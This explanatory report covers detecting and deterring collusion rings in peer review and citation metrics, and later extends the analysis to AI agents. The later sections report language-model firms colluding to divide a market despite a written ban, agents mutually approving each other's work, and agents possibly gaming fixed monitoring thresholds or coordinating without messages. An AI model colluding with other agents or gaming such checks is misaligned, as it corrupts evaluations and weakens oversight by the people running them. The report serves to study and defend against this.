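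The researchers added artificial rings to scores from ICLR 2021. Together, the three tests reliably detected rings once they had about 20 members, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of honest groups. But the most sensitive test detects reviewers who mark down outsiders, so it can't find a ring that only promotes its own members. The test for promotion needed rings of about 50 members.

The rate of false alarms may also be higher in practice, because the honest groups in the simulation were random reviewers, who have no special reason to like each other's work. Real specialists who share a taste in methods may score one another's papers generously without colluding, and the tests could flag them.

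### Why most flags can be wrong

Rings are probably rare, so even a good detector can flag more honest groups than rings. Suppose an organiser checks 10,000 groups, of which 50 are rings, with a detector that catches 80% of rings and flags 2% of honest groups. It flags 40 rings and 199 of the 9,950 honest groups, so about one in six flagged groups is a ring.

| Rings caught | Honest groups wrongly flagged | Flags on rings | Flags on honest groups | Share of flags that are right |
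|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 100% | 2% | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 20 | 67% |

Catching every ring barely helps, because the honest groups that cause the false alarms are so numerous. Reducing the false alarms helps much more.

A second test can clear most of the honest groups that the first test flagged if it makes different mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both tests will flag 32 rings and 4 honest groups, so eight flags in nine will be right. But if both tests mistake small specialities for rings, the second might flag half of the 199 honest groups that the first flagged, and only about 24% of the groups flagged by both would be rings. Counting citations in two slightly different ways is therefore much less useful than adding another kind of evidence, such as review scores or editors' instructions to authors.

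These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common real rings are. CIDRE's results don't provide an estimate, because 159 of the 184 groups it flagged had never faced suspension, and some of those may have been rings that Clarivate missed.

### The cost of a false alarm

False alarms can do harm. In 2018, Clarivate suppressed the scores of history-of-economics journals after one survey article had supplied much of those scores, though nobody found evidence of a deal. The editors of two of the journals wrote that the missing scores could also hurt the journals' authors, because several countries base national rankings on Clarivate's figures, and funders and promotion committees consult those rankings.

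According to Retraction Watch's *Journals punished by high-profile indexing service cry foul, demand a recount* (2018), Clarivate said that it inferred no bad motives and had no way to remove one article's citations from the calculation. Nicola Giocoli, who edited the journal that printed the survey, wrote in a comment at The Scholarly Kitchen that he had offered to label future surveys so that Clarivate's software could skip them. He said Clarivate refused and suggested that he stop publishing the surveys or limit their references to recent articles. Clarivate has since begun to leave out citations from retracted papers, so it can now exclude citations from at least some articles.

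The suppression was also hard to predict. A fourth journal, *History of Political Economy*, received 48 citations from the same survey, 52% of all the citations counted in its score, but kept its Impact Factor. *Observing through 2-Year Impact Windows* (Edwards and Meardon, 2020) suggests that its citation history with the donor journal may have looked less extreme, but Clarivate never explained why it treated the journals differently. The three suppressed journals returned to the ranking the next year, though Clarivate still withheld their 2017 scores.

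Edwards and Meardon also weaken part of the editors' defence. The editors had pointed to a similar survey in 2016 that caused no trouble, but it had 69 references, compared with 212 in the 2017 survey.

A better null model might not have prevented the false alarm. In most years, only about 3% or 4% of the references in these four journals go to papers from the previous two years, compared with about 13% in five leading general economics journals. A survey of recent work therefore stands out sharply even within this field, and CIDRE would probably have flagged it too. The statistics correctly showed that the survey had distorted the scores, but to find out whether anyone had colluded, Phil Davis had to look for ties between the people involved.

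The society behind *Land Degradation & Development* concluded that the journal's editor had coerced authors into citing it and his own work. The journal's Impact Factor rose fivefold within four years and it went from tenth to first place in its field, but it did not cross Clarivate's thresholds for suppression. Those thresholds are based on proportions, so a larger journal can receive more coerced citations than a small one before crossing them.

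### Which signals would carry over to AI agents

Apart from Zhou and colleagues' simulated reviewers, the studies above used records of human researchers, so it is an inference that their methods would work on AI agents.

An excess of endorsements within a group should still be a useful sign of collusion, but the null model would have to account for copies of one AI model making similar citations. This similarity also makes identical reference lists weaker evidence, because two copies could produce them without colluding. An operator could measure the baseline, rather than estimate it, by rerunning the population of agents with authors' names hidden.

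Deleting a suspected group's reviews should work for agents too, since an operator can recalculate every decision from its logs. But an ally's inflated score stands out only if the other reviewers judge independently. If those reviewers all run on the same model and overrate the paper, their scores will agree with the ally's.

Mutual approval is weaker evidence of collusion among agents. In the peer-verification game, many pairs of agents approved each other's work, but not in exchange for approval. A detector that counts mutual approvals would flag all of these pairs. It would also miss an owner whose many agents all endorse one account that doesn't need to endorse them back.

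AI agents may have no editorial boards, former co-authors or long publishing careers, so investigators might lack some of the evidence used to detect human rings, such as whether an author had ever cited a journal before. Investigators could instead check records of who owns each agent and what messages it has sent.

Every method that takes its baseline from the population works only if most members are honest, so a large ring would be as hard to detect among agents as among people. In the earlier example, the ring wrote 91% of the papers by the fourth round, so an operator would need a baseline from before the ring grew.

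False alarms about AI agents should do less harm, provided a flag leads to a test and not straight to a penalty. An operator can rerun the suspected agents with one of them prevented from endorsing the others, so even a detector that is right only one time in six could be worth running.

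## Rules that make collusion pay less

An organiser who can't tell which groups are rings can still change the rules so that every ring gains less. Such changes apply to everyone, so honest participants lose something too.

### Who judges whom

Conference software normally picks the assignment with the highest total similarity between reviewers and papers. A reviewer who knows this can bid in a way that makes getting a particular paper almost certain. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed drawing the assignment at random, with a cap on how likely any reviewer is to get any paper. Let F be the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, S their similarity and Q the cap. The software solves

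$$\max_F \sum_{p,r} F_{p,r}\,S_{p,r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r F_{p,r}=\ell_p, \qquad \sum_p F_{p,r}\le \ell_r, \qquad 0\le F_{p,r}\le Q_{p,r}.$$

This is the usual assignment problem, except that it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices and adds the cap. A second step then draws an assignment that matches those probabilities and gives every paper its full number of reviewers.

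On data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and three reviewers for each, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. The rest was lost because the cap spreads each paper's three places over at least six possible reviewers, some of whom know the topic less well. A cap of 10% was impossible at a small conference with 24 reviewers, because each paper would have needed at least 30 possible reviewers.

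The team also simulated a reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-closest expertise never got the paper without bidding, but always got it by bidding this way. The cap limited the reviewer's chance of getting the paper to 50%.

A cap on each reviewer's chance of being assigned to a paper is weaker against a ring. Six allies with a 50% chance each can fill all three places on a paper. Protecting against a ring of 20 would require the earlier cap of about 0.55%, which would spread each paper's places over more than 500 reviewers. An organiser who knows which reviewers are close to each other can also avoid assigning them to the same paper. When Jecmen and colleagues put reviewers into random groups of 15 and allowed only one per group on any paper, match quality fell no further.

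Random assignment of reviewers also makes collusive deals harder to enforce, because a member who doesn't get a promised review can't tell whether the partner broke the deal or wasn't assigned the paper.

A narrower remedy is to ban short *review cycles*. In a cycle of length three, Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ana's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) proves that finding an assignment without short cycles is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. This holds even if the ban only stops two people from reviewing each other's papers and everyone is qualified to review every paper.

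Assigning reviewers at real conferences is easier than in the worst case, because most papers have many possible reviewers. The team's quick method repeatedly adds the best remaining match that doesn't close a cycle. If a paper is still short of a reviewer, the method moves one from another paper and finds that paper a replacement. The team proved that this always works when there are enough possible reviewers and few conflicts of interest.

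Boehmer and colleagues tested the ban on samples of the ICLR 2018 data. With 900 papers, the standard assignment put 32% of reviewers in 2-cycles. An exact solver removed the 2-cycles and lowered match quality by at most 0.8% on average. The quick method lowered it by about 3.1%, or 3.3% when it also banned cycles of three and four. Recruiting more authors as reviewers made the problem worse under the standard assignment, because more papers then had an author who could take part in a cycle.

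The ban reduces the quality of reviewer assignments much less than a 50% cap does, because it rules out only assignments that close a cycle. However, like AAAI's restrictions for 2027, it doesn't stop reviewers who trade favourable reviews across conferences or accept money for them, whereas the cap limits them too.

### Votes that can't help the voter

When a group chooses a winner from among its own members, voters have a reason not to support their strongest rivals. A selection rule is *impartial* if nobody's vote affects their own chance of winning. Choosing the person with the most votes is not impartial. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) gives the example of two people who vote for each other and tie for first place. The one who loses the tie-break could have won by voting for someone else.

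Holzman and Moulin proved that any impartial rule that doesn't use chance must sometimes choose a person with no votes or pass over a person who has everyone else's vote.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) describes Alon and colleagues' partition mechanism, which randomly divides the members into voters and candidates. The candidate with the most votes from the voters wins. Voters can't win and candidates' votes don't count, so nobody can help themselves win by how they vote.

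If a coin toss makes each member a candidate or a voter, the most popular person is a candidate half the time, and on average half of that person's supporters are voters. The winner's expected support is therefore at least a quarter of the most popular person's. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) gives the same bound and reports that no impartial rule can guarantee more than half. Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014) proved in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* that an impartial rule can come close to the maximum when one person has many supporters.

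Suppose that Ana and Ben agree, before the coin tosses, to vote for each other. In a quarter of draws Ana is a voter and Ben a candidate, so Ben gains a vote. In another quarter the roles are reversed and Ana gains one. Ana's own vote never helps her directly, but promising it earns her Ben's vote. If the organiser announced the groups before anyone made a deal, the candidate would have no vote to offer in that round and could return the favour only in a later election. If each group instead elected a winner from the other, Ana and Ben could trade votes immediately when they were in different groups.

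Impartiality may even make trading votes easier. In an ordinary election, Ana's vote for Ben could make her lose the prize. The partition mechanism removes that risk, so her loss c from doing the favour is close to zero, and even impatient people have little reason to break the bargain. A secret ballot is a better defence, since Ana can't check whether Ben kept his promise.

A conference could use the same idea by dividing authors into two groups, having each group review only the other's papers, and accepting a fixed number of papers from each group. Nobody would then gain a place by marking down a paper they review. Two allies in the same group couldn't review each other, but allies in different groups could still trade favorable reviews. Each paper would also lose about half of its possible reviewers.

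### Discounting insiders' endorsements

Organisers can also change which endorsements count, without changing assignments or votes. The simplest rule ignores citations from co-authors, but this discards honest citations and misses rings whose members have never written together.

Prost combines this rule with several others in a design for a network where scientists would publish without journals. The network would ignore citations between co-authors and discount those from within a research community. With Prost's suggested settings, an inside citation in a community of n people counts for

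$$0.2+0.8\times\frac{50}{n+50}$$

of an outside one. That is 0.6 in a community of 50 and 0.28 in a community of 450. The discount is smaller in small communities because ignoring their members' judgements would penalise anyone who works in a narrow field.

The design also checks how much of an author's recognition is mutual and how much comes from outsiders. The author's rank depends on the lowest of the merit score and the scores from these checks. Traded endorsements raise the merit score but lower the other scores, so beyond some point they lower the rank.

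Prost tested the rule on artificial data. The table gives the change in an author's percentile rank after a ring added endorsements:

| Author | Endorsements added | Lowest score decides | Average of all scores | Merit score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 20 | −17.5 | −10.8 | +8.9 |
| Established | 100 | −58.2 | −14.8 | +26.2 |
| Newcomer | 20 | −48.3 | −15.3 | +23.6 |
| Newcomer | 100 | −61.7 | −11.8 | +37.5 |

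Averaging the scores was enough to make these rings lose rank. Using the lowest score instead mattered more against fake identities. With 400 fake endorsements, a newcomer gained 42 points under the average and lost 62 under the lowest-score rule. Small trades could still benefit authors under this rule, because merit was most authors' lowest score and the first few ring endorsements each raised it by about 0.5 to 1.6 points.

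The ring's size also mattered, because most of the checks compare authors with the rest of the population, and a large ring shifts that comparison. In a separate simulation, a ring with 5% of the authors ranked 45 points too high without any checks and 34 with them. A fixed limit on mutual recognition, which doesn't depend on the population, pushed the ring 27 points below honest authors of the same quality.

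This protection harms honest authors. The correlation between their rank and their true quality was 0.51 under the lowest-score rule and 0.62 under the average. The checks lowered the rank of 7% of honest authors, and 5% lost at least ten points, enough to trigger a human review.

Honest authors with unusual but legitimate habits were more likely to be examined. In one version, 30% of honest authors had a trait such as often returning recognition or having an audience mostly within their own field. Of these, 9.5% faced an examination, compared with 3.5% of other honest authors. Honest authors with few endorsements are also more likely to break the fixed limit by chance. If each endorsement an honest author receives has a 20% chance of being mutual, the author breaks the limit 5.8% of the time with five endorsements and 0.3% of the time with 20.

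### Penalties and enforced rules

A penalty can break up a ring if it makes keeping the bargain worse than cheating a partner. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested penalties on language models that ran two competing firms. Each firm decided how much of two products to make, and the firms could collude by leaving one product to each other. The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competition would produce. They ran each version of the market 90 times:

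| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The ban had no reliable effect. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, their average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 on a 0-to-4 scale after the researchers added the ban.

In the enforced version, a program monitored the firms' output and market shares. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the firm for a few rounds. A firm could reduce its fines by returning to competitive behaviour. Each round, the firms received a notice explaining their status and how to recover.

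The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. Either the threat alone rarely deterred the firms or the program also flagged innocent behaviour. The notices the firms received may have mattered as much as the fines, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In Cahyono's work on mutual approval, a penalty had much more effect on one model when a message explained it.

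The result is also partly circular, because the program punished the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines probably account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time.

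Penalties are safer for rules that a program can check directly, such as the requirement to receive a complete log before approving work, which Luo and colleagues built into a training reward. A ban on traded citations would be harder to enforce, because the enforcer would have to estimate how much citing is normal and could fine an honest group by mistake.

### Checking the work itself

A score is harder to inflate if it depends on something that endorsers can't supply. A held-out test is one example, because praise from other agents doesn't improve a model's accuracy on unseen problems. The method works only for research with a measurable result, and only if the problems stay hidden.

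Replication covers more kinds of work but can take as many resources as the original experiment. In Research City, a lab with no part in an earlier study rebuilt the whole training process and reran both ordinary training and the new method. Its results for ordinary training differed from the original lab's, so it had to use its own as the baseline. It found a larger advantage for the new method than the first lab had, but other labs that tested the claim did not all agree.

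Asaria and colleagues write that a proposal to test a claim can win funding whether or not the claim holds up. A lab therefore loses no computing power by reporting a failure, though its reputation may suffer if only positive results count as success. The designers still list collusion as an open problem, since agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Two labs that regularly test each other's claims could learn to test them less strictly.

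A ring can't avoid random audits by staying small or hiding its pattern of endorsements. But if an organiser audits 2% of reviews, the chance of catching any one dishonest review is at most 2%, so the penalty has to be large. Auditors also have to judge the work well enough to recognise an undeserved endorsement.

Outside checks can require more attention than criticised papers receive. In Prost's simulations of a proposed network, a reader could stake some reputation on a criticism, which the system would later compare with how unconnected readers received the paper. About 98% of honest criticisms remained unsettled. By the time of the comparison, criticised papers had an average of only 1.4 readings by unconnected readers, compared with 79 for endorsed papers.

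Reserving 15% of everyone's reading for criticised papers reduced the unsettled share to 81%. It also lowered the correlation between authors' rank and quality from 0.85 to 0.73 and made an average newcomer's paper less likely to attract readers. Prost suggests instead using randomly chosen panels only when enough reputation is at stake, but has not tested this.

### Dropping the metric

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding the metric. If citations no longer affect jobs, funding or computing power, nobody gains by trading them, and there is no need to detect rings or risk punishing an honest field. Italian professors cited themselves more after Italy introduced citation thresholds, so removing such thresholds might reverse some of the increase. A committee that reads the work can also notice a padded reference list, which a citation count can't show.

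But committee members can trade favours too. One may support a colleague's candidate this year in return for support next year, and peer-review rings already trade judgements this way. These trades may be harder to detect than traded citations because committee discussions, unlike reference lists, are usually private. Honest experts also disagree a great deal, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed, so one generous vote for an ally would hardly stand out.

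Metrics can also restrain favouritism. After Italy introduced its thresholds, far fewer unproductive scholars won promotion. Dropping the thresholds could therefore reduce citation trading but give committees more freedom to promote their friends. Secret ballots and random selection of committee members would make such favours harder to arrange, though secret ballots would also hide the favours from investigators.

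Asaria and colleagues propose a lottery among proposals near the funding line, to stop early winners from building up an advantage. This may do little against rings. If proposals are spread evenly around the line, a small boost from an ally turns fewer rejections into certain acceptances than it would without a lottery, but it gives more proposals a chance of winning, so the average gain is the same.
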